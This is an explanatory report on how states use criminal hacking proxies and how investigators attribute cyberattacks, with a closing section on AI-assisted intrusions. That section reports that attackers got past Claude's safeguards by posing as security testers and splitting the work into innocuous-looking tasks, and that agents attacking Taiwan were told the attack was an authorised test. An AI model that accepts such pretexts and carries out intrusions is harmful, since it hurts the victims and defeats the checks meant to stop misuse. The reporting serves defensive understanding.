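i-Soon's founder, Wu Haibo, once joked with a colleague about going for "41" drinks with another contractor, Chengdu 404, to celebrate its being "verified" by the FBI. He meant the charges that US prosecutors had announced in September 2020 against members of APT41, the label that security researchers use for a set of Chinese hackers. Three of the five accused hackers worked through Chengdu 404.

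The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged* describes intrusions at more than 100 companies and other organisations. The hackers allegedly stole source code and business data, broke into government networks in India and Vietnam, and targeted pro-democracy politicians and activists in Hong Kong. They also used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency and launched a ransomware attack on an anti-poverty charity. Two of them hacked video game companies to create and sell in-game currency, and used that access to sabotage other groups running the same fraud. Malaysian police arrested two businessmen accused of helping to sell the proceeds.

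The public evidence that APT41 worked for the Chinese state is weaker than the evidence against i-Soon. According to Dawn (2020), court filings show that one defendant, Jiang Lizhi, boasted to a colleague in 2012 that the MSS protected him, and indicated that the protection depended on not hacking inside China. He may have been showing off. Dawn also noted that the charges gave no direct political motive. Spying on Hong Kong activists is hard to explain as a way to make money, but a customer may have paid the hackers for it without directing them.

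The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Cybercrime Moonlighting* recounts how the security company FireEye identified two work schedules for a hacking group, one for state-sponsored operations and one outside those hours. One member had advertised hacking services during the second. FireEye concluded that the members were contractors rather than soldiers or full-time officials. The schedules fit people with a day job and a criminal sideline, but they would not establish who ordered any particular intrusion, since contractors sometimes do state work outside their usual hours.

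The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* alleges the same mixture more directly, accusing two men of working with the ministry's Guangdong branch while also stealing for personal profit. If the allegations are true, these hackers and APT41 are criminal proxies in the full sense. i-Soon is harder to classify because it broke the laws of its victims' countries mainly for customers that included its own country's police.

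Contracts change how people deal with the principal–agent problem but do not remove it. By 2022 i-Soon owed Chengdu 404 more than a million yuan, about $140,000, and relations between the two had soured. Chengdu 404 later sued i-Soon over a software development contract.

### QTFY

The most recent American case involves "QTFY", a name that a group of Chinese hackers use for themselves and their tools. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI, the NSA and CNMF (a US military cyber unit), links the group to Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a company founded in 2018. The company did business with MSS units, one of which had also given i-Soon two contracts in 2019. Its hackers include former soldiers who used their contacts to get contracts and subcontracts. The hackers also bought and sold hacking tools and access to victims'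 networks through freelance brokers.

The group built QScan, a platform that searched the internet for vulnerable systems and could exploit them. It handled more than two million tasks on one day in 2024. A second platform, QTRouter, hid the source of attacks by routing traffic through commercial services and hijacked household and office devices. Between 2018 and 2026 the group probed or attacked targets including the US Department of Energy, a children's hospital, power companies and the Senate. Many of the attempts in the advisory's timeline failed, but in May 2024 the hackers took data from more than 300 organisations around the world.

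Technical attribution is harder when customers share a supplier's network. An investigator who traces an attack to QTRouter has identified the service but not the user, who could be one of the company's own hackers or someone at a ministry. The American agencies have partly overcome this problem with traces left by users in four parts of China, which indicate that government personnel used QTRouter alongside the company's staff.

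MeriTalk reported that the Justice Department and the FBI announced on 26 August 2026 that they had seized internet domains the two platforms relied on, making both inoperable. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, counted this as the third disruption since December 2023 of a network of hijacked devices that supported Chinese state espionage. The second network disrupted had run for more than four years before the US government stopped it. A sister network of the first has more than doubled in size since the first went down.

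SWP says China's military keeps the riskiest operations under its own command, while the MSS leaves much of its spying to contractors. QTFY does not fit neatly into this division, because Uren lists both the army and the MSS among its customers, and QTFY repeatedly probed the kinds of infrastructure that an army might want to disable in a war. The published evidence does not show that the group was preparing sabotage.

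Some companies in this business are not really private. In one case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that officers of the MSS's Hainan branch set up a front company to hide the government's role and managed the hackers who worked there. If so, the company was part of the ministry, much as Impuls allegedly was part of the GRU.

### American companies with permission to hack

In August 2026 the United States announced that it would hire companies to break into foreign computers too. American contractors had long built hacking tools for federal officials to use. Donald Trump's memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026) now lets vetted companies carry out operations themselves against foreign criminal groups, either to spy on them or to disrupt and destroy their systems.

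Each company must sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which may require it to post a bond of at least $1 million that it forfeits if it breaks the terms. Two officials, one from each department, must approve every operation in writing. They may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force under international law. Companies can also collect threat information from private clients and use it to propose operations.

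A participating company would be a proxy, and the United States its sponsor. The memorandum puts the companies under the government's direction and control, so Washington would find it very hard to disown an approved operation. The United States has charged the eight i-Soon employees with similar conduct on behalf of their own government. i-Soon allegedly spied on journalists, dissidents and foreign ministries, while the American companies may attack only criminals, but a country whose citizen owns the hacked server might object to either kind of operation. The public can't check how officials choose the targets, because part of the guidance is in a classified annex.

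The memorandum defines an eligible target as a foreign group that is neither part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials are to assume that a group meets this test unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Evil Corp would probably have qualified even while it was allegedly taking tasks from Russian intelligence, because nobody claims that Russia directed everything it did. Moscow might see an attack on such a group as an attack on its own operations. Washington could also treat a gang as private when approving an attack on it and as state-sponsored when charging its members.

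eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* quotes Nick Carr of Microsoft, who considers attribution the biggest problem with the idea: "People are regularly and willingly wrong on pretty important incidents." Uren was more enthusiastic and suggested targeting Qilin, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that claimed to have stolen files from a US law enforcement agency.

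### Ransoms, access and North Korea

Anyone who has broken into a company's network for a government can also make money from it, by selling the access or by locking the computers and demanding a ransom. SWP reports that Chinese contractors sometimes install ransomware on networks they have entered. They may want to earn something before the victim shuts them out, or to make investigators think the whole intrusion was an ordinary crime, and the victim can't tell which from the ransom note.

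States and criminals can also share a supplier. A network based in Russia developed two versions of DanaBot, a program that steals information and loads other malicious software. Criminal affiliates could use one for fraud or ransomware. The other was for espionage, and its users stole messages from military, diplomatic and government targets. SWP calls those users unidentified and only "possibly" state hackers. The stolen data went only to servers in Russia, which suggests a Russian customer but could also mean that the developers felt safe there. In *The Influence-Cybercrime Nexus*, Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir (2026) argue that such suppliers deliberately keep their distance from state clients and are easy to replace, so removing one does little to stop the client.

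The North Korean state steals money through its own hackers. SWP cites an estimate that they stole about $3 billion between 2017 and 2023, much of it from cryptocurrency exchanges and similar businesses. Units of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main military intelligence agency, steal partly to pay for spying that supports the country's nuclear and weapons programmes. Between 2021 and 2023 Andariel, a group linked to the bureau, extorted ransoms from health care organisations in the United States and South Korea and spent the money on servers and other equipment. Investigators later saw the same equipment used in break-ins at government agencies, armed forces and companies working on missiles and uranium processing.

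North Korea's hackers work for the state, so the word "proxy", which refers to a non-state group, does not suit them. Once investigators have shown that the thieves belong to the bureau, they don't also need to prove a gang's ties to the government. North Korea can deny that its people were responsible, but it can't blame criminals it failed to control. If one of its units rented ransomware from a foreign gang, the state would be the affiliate and the gang would take a share of its earnings, reversing the usual roles.

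North Korea also uses private individuals. It places its own technicians in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, with the help of people who host laptops for them or file employment records. The scheme has spread to at least eight US states and several European countries. SWP says many of the helpers do not know whom they are helping. Questioning a helper who believes he is doing a freelancer a favour may reveal very little about the state behind the scheme.

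Even state employees can act on their own. In late 2024 some of the technicians, once discovered, began threatening to publish data they had stolen. The security company Mandiant thought they were trying to make money as they left. According to DTEX, another security company, in a few cases they threatened to give North Korean hacking groups access to the employer's network.

### Attacks disguised as ransomware

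A government can also imitate criminals without involving any. NotPetya, which spread around the world in June 2017, looked like ransomware. SWP explains that NotPetya's makers took the encryption part of an existing ransomware tool and changed it so that the program spread out of control and nobody could decrypt the files. Extortion depends on victims believing that they will get their data back if they pay, so this design is good evidence that the makers wanted destruction more than money.

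The design does not show which government was responsible. SWP, like Britain, attributes the attack to the GRU's Unit 74455. An investigator would need other evidence to trace the attack to the unit, such as its servers, its earlier tools or intelligence about its members. Ruling out profit as a motive narrows the list of suspects, but a clumsy gang could also release ransomware that fails to unlock files.

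In April 2020, a researcher at the Chinese contractor Sichuan Silence used a previously unknown weakness to target 81,000 firewalls and get into the networks behind them. When victims started to repair the damage, he released ransomware to cover up the intrusions. The US Treasury said in 2024 that the attack could have made an energy company's oil rigs malfunction and endangered their crews. SWP presents the case as an example of the risks a ministry may unintentionally take on when it uses contractors. The decision to risk the crews' lives may have been made by one employee trying to avoid getting caught.

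SWP describes a GRU hacking unit that bought stolen passwords on criminal markets and used them to enter ministries, defence companies and newsrooms in NATO and EU countries. Dutch intelligence services found that this made the group hard to distinguish from other known Russian hackers. Indictments have made such methods more attractive, because investigators now watch the best-known GRU units closely. Posing as criminals is also easier than framing another state, as the makers of Olympic Destroyer tried to do, because anyone can buy criminal tools.

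### What the counts leave out

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) is a database that a research consortium compiles from open-source reporting. According to an SWP publication whose author belongs to the consortium, 29 per cent of the operations in the database have a link to a state. Of the state-backed threats to Europe and its partners since 2000, more than 70 per cent came from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. That second figure excludes ordinary crime, so it is not the four countries' share of all hacking.

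Bund also found that only 3.6 per cent of the incidents traced to Russia had a target inside Russia. The equivalent share was about 7 per cent for China, about 30 per cent for the United States and roughly half for EU countries. He takes the low Russian share as a sign of the bargain under which Russian gangs spare Russian victims. That bargain is well documented, but differences in reporting may explain part of the gap. A European database is less likely to record an attack on a Russian company that pays a ransom quietly, or appears only in a local news story, than one on a German hospital.

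Publicly reported cases are a biased sample. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, while spies try to stay hidden, so the public hears about a larger share of ransomware attacks than of espionage. After studying the leak from i-Soon, one medium-sized company, the BfV judged it extremely likely that a large number of successful attacks around the world had gone undetected. Attacks may also take years to come to light. The American advisory was published in 2026, and the earliest QTFY operation it lists dates from 2018, so figures for recent years will probably change.

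Proxies distort the count further, because their sponsors want investigators to treat the attacks as crime. Until someone connects it to the sponsor, a successful operation by a criminal proxy appears in the statistics as ordinary crime or patriotic hacktivism, if it appears at all. The known cases are therefore those in which concealment failed, because an employee leaked files, a hacker travelled abroad or officials talked too freely online.

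SWP observes that Western analysts have concentrated on the same four states for more than a decade, which makes those states' operations more likely to be noticed and reported. Attacks on Russian or Chinese targets, including those by the volunteers of the IT Army of Ukraine, are counted only if the database's compilers see a report of them. The low number of Western cases is therefore weak evidence that Western governments seldom use proxies.

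These biases push the 29 per cent figure in both directions. Undetected espionage and states that successfully pose as criminals make it too low. But analysts and journalists write more about suspected spying than about ransomware attacks on small businesses, and companies that pay a ransom often prefer to keep quiet, which would make it too high. The figure describes what people have detected, reported and attributed, so it would be a mistake to use it as the probability that a state was behind the next attack.

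## How investigators trace an attack to a group and then to a government

Investigators usually start with one intrusion, trace the servers and software behind it, look for related attacks, and then try to identify the people responsible and finally whoever those people were working for. The order can vary because an intelligence service sometimes learns of an operation before the victim detects it. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) separate three questions: how the intruders worked, what kind of operation it was, and who was responsible and why. Technicians can often answer the first from the files left behind, but files alone don't establish motive, so the answers tend to become less certain as the questions become more political.

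### From an intrusion to a group

The first evidence is in the victim's computers. Technicians look for an internet address they know to be malicious, a file whose digital fingerprint matches known malware, or a sequence of actions they have seen before. The victim holds this evidence, often together with a security company it has hired. If nothing seems broken, some organisations improve their defences without asking who got in. Some intruders also leave few traces. They log in with stolen passwords, use the administrators' tools and delete the logs, so their activity looks much like an employee's.

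Servers are useful evidence because attackers reuse them to save money. If the attackers rented a server, the rental company may have registration and payment records. If they own it, investigators may learn where they are. A hijacked home router leads only to a household that knows nothing about the attack. Private firms hold most of these records, often in other countries. Hakmeh and colleagues recommend giving these firms clear obligations, and legal protection when they help. If the intruders used a commercial AI model, its developer may also have logs.

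Software can connect attacks in a similar way. Researchers were reasonably certain that the people who wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, also wrote the spying program Duqu, because the two shared code that was not widely available. Shared code is weak evidence of a common author if anyone can download it. One supplier may also equip several groups. QTFY had customers besides the Chinese government, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks*.

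Analysts then group intrusions that share servers, tools, targets and habits, and give the cluster a name, such as APT1 or Volt Typhoon. Each cluster is a hypothesis that the same people carried out all of its intrusions. Companies group intrusions differently, so one company's cluster may be two of another's.

A group's working hours and language can suggest where it is based. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers in 2014, they noted that the hackers' servers were active during Shanghai business hours and went quiet at lunchtime and at weekends. A spying program called Careto contained Spanish slang that the Russian researchers who found it thought a non-native speaker would be very unlikely to know. Both kinds of clue are easy to fake, and Shanghai shares its time zone with Singapore and Perth. Rid and Buchanan report that investigators use such clues mainly to corroborate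 what they already suspect.

Investigators can usually name a person only if that person has made a mistake. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had also used in a post that included his real email address. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, traced the online name "cpyy" through registration data to a man called Chen Ping. Chen had posted photographs in a folder labelled "office" that showed military hats and a recognisable building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Hartley used only public information, but police can also demand records from email companies. Security firms disagree about the value of such research, partly because an online name may not belong to the person who seems to own it.

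### From a group to its sponsor

Chen's photographs linked him to his employer, the state. The same kind of research on a ransomware gang might reveal a member's name, face and address without showing whether any official had asked for the attack.

At that point investigators need evidence of a relationship, and most of it lies outside the victim's network. Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources investigators can use the "aperture". In Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US government networks that came to light in 1998, investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications and human informants. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Private companies rarely have such sources.

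In the proxy cases that have become public, the link between hackers and a government has come from payments and instructions (Yahoo), a leak (i-Soon) or traces that government users left on a contractor's system (QTFY). Such evidence can mislead. A hacker whose messages are intercepted may be boasting about his friends in the security services. A payment to an officer could be a bribe for protection, and a payment from one could be for data the gang had already stolen. Informers may want money or a shorter sentence, and leakers often have a grudge. A login that looks careless may be deliberate. Two pieces of evidence are much stronger than one if they come from sources that could not have influenced each other.

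Analysts use standard terms to express uncertainty. "Likely" refers to the probability that a claim is true, while "low", "medium" (or "moderate") and "high" confidence refer to the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. For example, Mandiant assessed with moderate confidence that CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn and two other groups were coordinating with the GRU, according to CSIS's *How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian Cybercrime*. US prosecutors later alleged a much closer tie between CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn and the GRU.

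The phrases are easy to misuse. Mandiant once assessed with medium confidence that a cluster of activity was Volt Typhoon, and added that it had not itself seen the group break into a particular product. Mandiant was describing only its own observations, but China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) took this to contradict an American warning that the group had exploited the product, as The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* explains.

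### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a destructive program that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Games' computer systems and shut down display monitors. It also hit two ski resort hotels, a French IT company and a firm that made software for ski resorts. Different commentators suspected China, North Korea and Russia, whose athletes were under a doping ban. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned that the program's similarities to the code of several unrelated groups might be a deliberate attempt to confuse researchers.

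The clearest clues led to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. The security company Kaspersky, which had access to a server at one of the hotels, described these clues on its research site, Securelist. The program's file-wiping component worked in almost the same way as earlier Lazarus software. The analysts considered this a weak link, but they then found a much stronger one in the file's "Rich header", a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to most programs they build. It lists which tools made the program and how many components each contributed. The header in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in a Lazarus file, and SecurityWeek reported that it matched no other file in Kaspersky's database.

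The analysts checked whether the header matched the program it came with. The header listed components from Visual Studio 6, an old set of Microsoft tools. But the program referred to a Windows file that did not exist when those tools came out, and it began with the kind of instructions that only the 2010 version produces. When the analysts built a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools, they got a completely different header. They concluded that the attackers had copied theirs from a Lazarus file.

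A second version of the program supported this. Someone in France had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning service on the afternoon of the attack. According to its timestamp, the attackers had built it less than two hours after they hit the hotels. They had removed a one-hour delay before the computers shut down, and the header was genuine. The analysts thought the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to forge it. Timestamps can be forged too, but the mismatch in the first version doesn't depend on a timestamp.

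Some readers may have distrusted Kaspersky's findings because it is a Russian company and Russia was among the suspects. But the company identified the files it compared, so anyone who had them could repeat the comparison.

Proving that the fingerprint was forged did not show who had forged it. Vitaly Kamluk, one of the researchers, was certain that the attackers had planted it but said he did not know who they were, according to SBS. North Korea could in principle have planted a flawed clue pointing to itself, though that would have been an odd risk to take. The United States charged officers of the GRU's Unit 74455 with the attack in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the Games.

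### What a clue is worth

Bayes's rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a possible false flag weakens the evidence for an attribution. Suppose B's cabinet wants to know whether A's intelligence service tasked the gang that blacked out the power company. B's analysts start with a probability of 0.3, based on what they know of the gang and of A.

An informer then reports that the gang's leader met one of A's officers a week before the attack. B's analysts estimate an 80 per cent chance of receiving such a report if A had tasked the gang with the attack, and a 20 per cent chance if it had not, since gang leaders also meet officers to pay bribes. The report is therefore four times as likely if A tasked the gang.

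Bayes's rule multiplies the starting odds by that ratio. A probability of 0.3 is odds of 3 to 7, which become 12 to 7, or a probability of 12/19, about 0.63.

Now suppose that a third state wants B to blame A and could have fed the informer his story. B's analysts decide that this raises the chance of receiving the report if A is innocent from 20 to 40 per cent. The report is now only twice as likely if A tasked the gang as if it did not, so the odds become 6 to 7 and the probability about 0.46. The probability falls even though nobody has shown that the report is false, because B now accepts that someone might have invented it.

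Whether 0.63 is enough depends on what B means to do and how bad each possible mistake would be. If punishing an innocent A would be as bad as letting a guilty A go unpunished, B should punish A when the probability is above one half, which means punishing A in the first case but not the second. If punishing an innocent A would be twice as bad, the threshold rises to two thirds, and B should not punish A in either case. B could still ask A to question the gang's leader, because that would do little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Edwards and Axelrod (2017) modeled this choice as a game in which a victim may do best to tolerate some attacks, depending on what it knows and how vulnerable the attacker is.

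B could also wait for more evidence. A second, independent clue as strong as the original report would raise the probability that A is guilty from 0.63 to about 0.87. A second informer who had heard the story from the first would add almost nothing. To get from 0.3 to 0.9 in one step, B would need evidence 21 times more likely if A were guilty than if A were innocent.

Analysts cannot measure these quantities, and prejudice can distort the starting figure. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran ordered it. Writing the numbers down at least lets a sceptical minister ask how the analysts chose the 0.3.

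### The dispute over Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand reported that a hacking group had broken into critical services on Guam and the US mainland. They said the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group, which it named Volt Typhoon, was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

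American agencies, backed by their partners, raised this assessment to high confidence the following February, in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its co-authors had helped victims investigate and found that the intruders had been inside some networks for at least five years, did very little there, and kept returning to steal fresh passwords. In one case the intruders had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second. Spies normally take information, but CISA's industry partners had not seen the group remove any.

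This is good evidence about purpose, and the stated confidence level also applies to purpose, while the agencies largely take Chinese sponsorship as given. EuRepoC's *Advanced Persistent Threat Profile VoltFlax Typhoon* (2024) found no public information about the group's members or organisation, so outsiders cannot trace the group through named people as they could with Chen Ping.

CVERC made the same complaint in *Volt Typhoon* (2024), published that April, and offered another explanation. It collected the 29 malware samples that Microsoft and the five governments had listed, and found 13 of them on VirusTotal, a public malware database that associated them with five internet addresses. All five addresses were also in a report on the ransomware gang Dark Power by the security company ThreatMon, in a list hidden behind a picture on the back cover. CVERC concluded that Volt Typhoon was probably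 a criminal group and that American agencies had blamed China to win larger budgets. Global Times quoted Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, who called Volt Typhoon a ransomware organisation without state support.

In a later report, CVERC cited an anonymous source who said that US intelligence had pressed ThreatMon to remove the addresses. ThreatMon's technology chief, Gökhan Yüceler, denied this in The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*. He said the company removed them because further analysis suggested they might be wrong, and that unrelated groups can share such indicators. CVERC's own tables support his second point. They connect two of the five addresses to all 13 samples, which could mean either that the gang controlled the addresses or that they belonged to an ordinary service that many programs contact.

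The ransomware theory also does not fit the behaviour well. By CVERC's account, Dark Power attacked and blackmailed at least ten institutions in March 2023 alone. Such a gang would be unlikely to spend five years inside a water utility without asking for a ransom.

In a third report, which China Daily (2024) published in October 2024, CVERC shifted its emphasis to accusing the United States of running false-flag operations with software designed to mislead investigators. SentinelOne's *China's Influence Ops* found no new evidence in the report, only old leaked American documents. Such documents can show that American agencies have tools for blaming others, but not that anyone used those tools in this case.

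The most direct public evidence that China sponsored the Volt Typhoon intrusions came from a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024. A Chinese official there made remarks about the intrusions that most of the American delegation took as a tacit admission and a warning over Taiwan, according to an April 2025 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. A former US official described the remarks as indirect and somewhat ambiguous, and China's foreign ministry rejected the report. China might have wanted Washington to believe the accusation without confirming it, since a threat to American infrastructure deters only if Americans think it is real.

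In October 2026, Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecommunications company Lumen, reported that Volt Typhoon had routed its traffic through constantly changing chains of hijacked devices since late 2023. The group could build a new chain in under two minutes, and its sessions lasted about four hours on average. The researchers had notified hundreds of victims but warned that they had not seen everything, according to Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*. This much effort to avoid notice makes a ransomware gang an even less plausible culprit and suggests a patient, well-funded organisation, but it does not identify the country.

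The public evidence strongly supports the American account of the group's purpose and gives very little support to China's claim that criminals were responsible. Given the targets and the Geneva remarks, Chinese sponsorship seems by far the most likely explanation, but outsiders still have to take much of the case on trust.

### Better tracing and withheld proof

Attribution has improved a great deal since Moonlight Maze. Security companies now compete to publish detailed reports and check one another's work. A telecommunications company can follow an attacker across its network while government agencies work inside the victims' systems. SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* describes a surge in attribution, which now extends to criminal groups that threaten critical infrastructure and to espionage that prepares for sabotage. *China's attribution strategy has changed; it's time for us to catch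 up* (Weber, 2025) urges Western governments and their partners to make more accusations jointly.

Attackers have improved as well. They read the same reports and correct the mistakes that gave others away, and the hijacked networks they use are cheap and deniable. Much of the investigators' progress has been in identifying groups, but connecting a gang to a government still depends heavily on secret sources or luck.

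Governments often have more proof than they publish, because they can lose the source of an intercepted message by releasing it. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, described an attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later. The press took this as an accusation, but he gave no evidence. The 2014 charges against the Chinese officers gave much more information, including names, victims and the times when files left the victims' networks. Even so, prosecutors gave fewer forensic details than Mandiant had published about the same unit 15 months earlier.

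Rid and Buchanan argue that officials keep too much secret. Publishing details makes an accusation more credible, lets outsiders find errors and helps other potential victims protect themselves. It can also interrupt an operation. After Mandiant exposed the Chinese unit in February 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level for almost 160. These benefits are greatest for technical evidence, which investigators can often publish without exposing a person. An informer inside A's intelligence service is harder to replace, and his evidence is the most likely to settle whether A sponsored the attack.

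## What AI changes in attacks and in tracing them

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into computer networks. It spent ten days tracing the operation and banned the accounts as it found them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

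The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. People chose the targets, and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The hackers got round Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by giving it small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

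Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based this partly on the operation's speed, which peaked at several requests a second. But Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so it would have missed anyone who planned the campaign or studied the stolen files elsewhere. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. A criminal group that Anthropic caught the following year had built such checks into its automated workflow.

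Anthropic did not publish its reasons for blaming the Chinese state. The hackers mostly used freely available security-testing tools, so investigators would have learned little by comparing their code with that of earlier attacks. The account details and the text of the hackers' requests may have been conclusive, but outsiders can't check.

### The intrusion in Taiwan

In early July 2026, up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking the Taiwanese government. They mapped 21 systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream, an Israeli security firm, disclosed the attack in August, and *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) summarises the firm's findings. The hackers built their system from two open-source agent frameworks, which are free programs that let a model plan a task, use tools and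 divide up the work. They too told the model that the attack was an authorised test.

Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the incident and said its monitors had noticed unusual activity in July, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). Claude had already helped hackers get into government agencies in 2025, so whether this was the first such attack depends on how much human involvement "autonomous" allows. Kevin Surace, a security executive quoted by SC Media, preferred "near-autonomous" because people had chosen the targets, set the objectives and assembled the framework.

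There is little evidence of who carried out the attacks. TechRadar reported that Dream recovered an archive of the attackers' files, which included documentation in Simplified Chinese, used in mainland China, and stolen data in Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan. The stolen data only helps to identify the victims. Simplified Chinese is a weak clue to the attackers, because Singapore uses it too and a language model will write it for anyone. Liu reports in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that Taiwanese officials said the attacks came from overseas, but neither they nor Dream would confirm a country. Dream could not determine which model the agents had used, so investigators did not know which developer, if any, might have records.

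### The reports of September 2026

Two reports published within days of each other in September 2026 describe a much wider range of attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) summarises the other report, by Google's threat intelligence team.

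| Attacker | Targets and scale | Work done by AI | Basis for identifying the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies (Anthropic) | More than 20 organisations, mainly governments, embassies and drone makers in Ukraine and Europe | Ran phishing campaigns, sorted stolen data and rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it | Language, methods and targets, which fit public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard |
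| Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha (Anthropic) | About 50 organisations in several regions | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock, with more than a dozen possible finds in one month | Anthropic identified two of them as university students |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective (Anthropic) | Many companies, including about 200 customers of one software supplier | Did nearly all the work in one theft of access tokens from more than 40 organisations in 34 hours | Shared methods and aims |
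| French-speaking hacktivist (Anthropic) | 42 organisations, including European political parties and media; access to at least 14 | Managed teams of agents and helped to write an exploit | Language; apparently one person |
| Unnamed criminal group (Google) | Thousands of stolen credentials in under six hours | Ran the campaign through a multi-agent framework | Financial motive |

The Russian operation was the closest to a conventional state campaign. Western governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR. Its operators intervened mainly to adjust the automated workflows, and some scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' files without human involvement. The evidence for its origin is still of a kind investigators used long before AI.

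### Whether small groups now have a state's reach

Anthropic concludes that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. Townsend (2026) reports a similar view from Google in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

The hacktivist is the best evidence for the claim. This one person found a previously undocumented way to take over websites, used it against at least four, and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a dark-web search engine where anyone could look up people associated with the targeted movement. A few years ago, such a campaign would have suggested a funded team. The Changsha students searched for software flaws, which governments used to pay specialists to do. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026)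 notes that Google found a criminal group with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that Google believes AI helped to develop it. It was the first such case that Google had identified.

But "reach" in these cases means speed and number of victims. Most of the break-ins relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and Anthropic found that people had directed every step of several of the most serious ones. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so the sample doesn't show how often small groups fail. None resembles Volt Typhoon's five years inside American infrastructure. A state can also place informers, wait for years, and put stolen military secrets to use. AI doesn't protect anyone from arrest, either. One French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate left a server address and several access codes exposed, and may be at risk of arrest by French police.

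Attackers still differ in skill, but the skill that sets them apart has changed. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and found that the most dangerous users stood out less for technical ability than for how well they organised AI into a working system. Criminals can learn to do this too, especially when the software for it is free to download.

Bayes's rule shows how much AI could weaken a clue. Suppose a certain level of skill was once four times as common in state-backed attacks as in others. Finding it would have raised a 0.3 probability of state backing to 0.63, the same increase that the informer's report produced in the blackout example. If AI has reduced the ratio to 1.2, the same skill raises the probability only to 0.34, and an accusation that relied on it would now need other evidence.

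Anthropic suggests that intent now separates states from criminals better than skill does. Judging by intent works for the Russian group, which spent days studying stolen drone technology, but it works less well for proxies, whose motives are mixed by definition. A foreign government might have wanted the hacktivist's list of party supporters as much as a private enemy of the party did. The Changsha students collected foreign military documents that an intelligence service would want, and Anthropic calls their work espionage but names no sponsor. When they attacked by hand, they concentrated on victims inside China, which would be odd if they were relying on the protection that one APT41 hacker boasted about. One of them was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company, so they may have been building a portfolio.

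### Whether states need criminals less

An intelligence service that can run AI agents on its own servers has less need for criminals' skills and access. AI agents also don't boast, travel abroad or use their access for private fraud. Such fraud is a problem for sponsors. Lawfare quotes a US Treasury statement that some hackers working for Iran's intelligence ministry put their own profits ahead of the ministry's operations and attacked Iranian companies.

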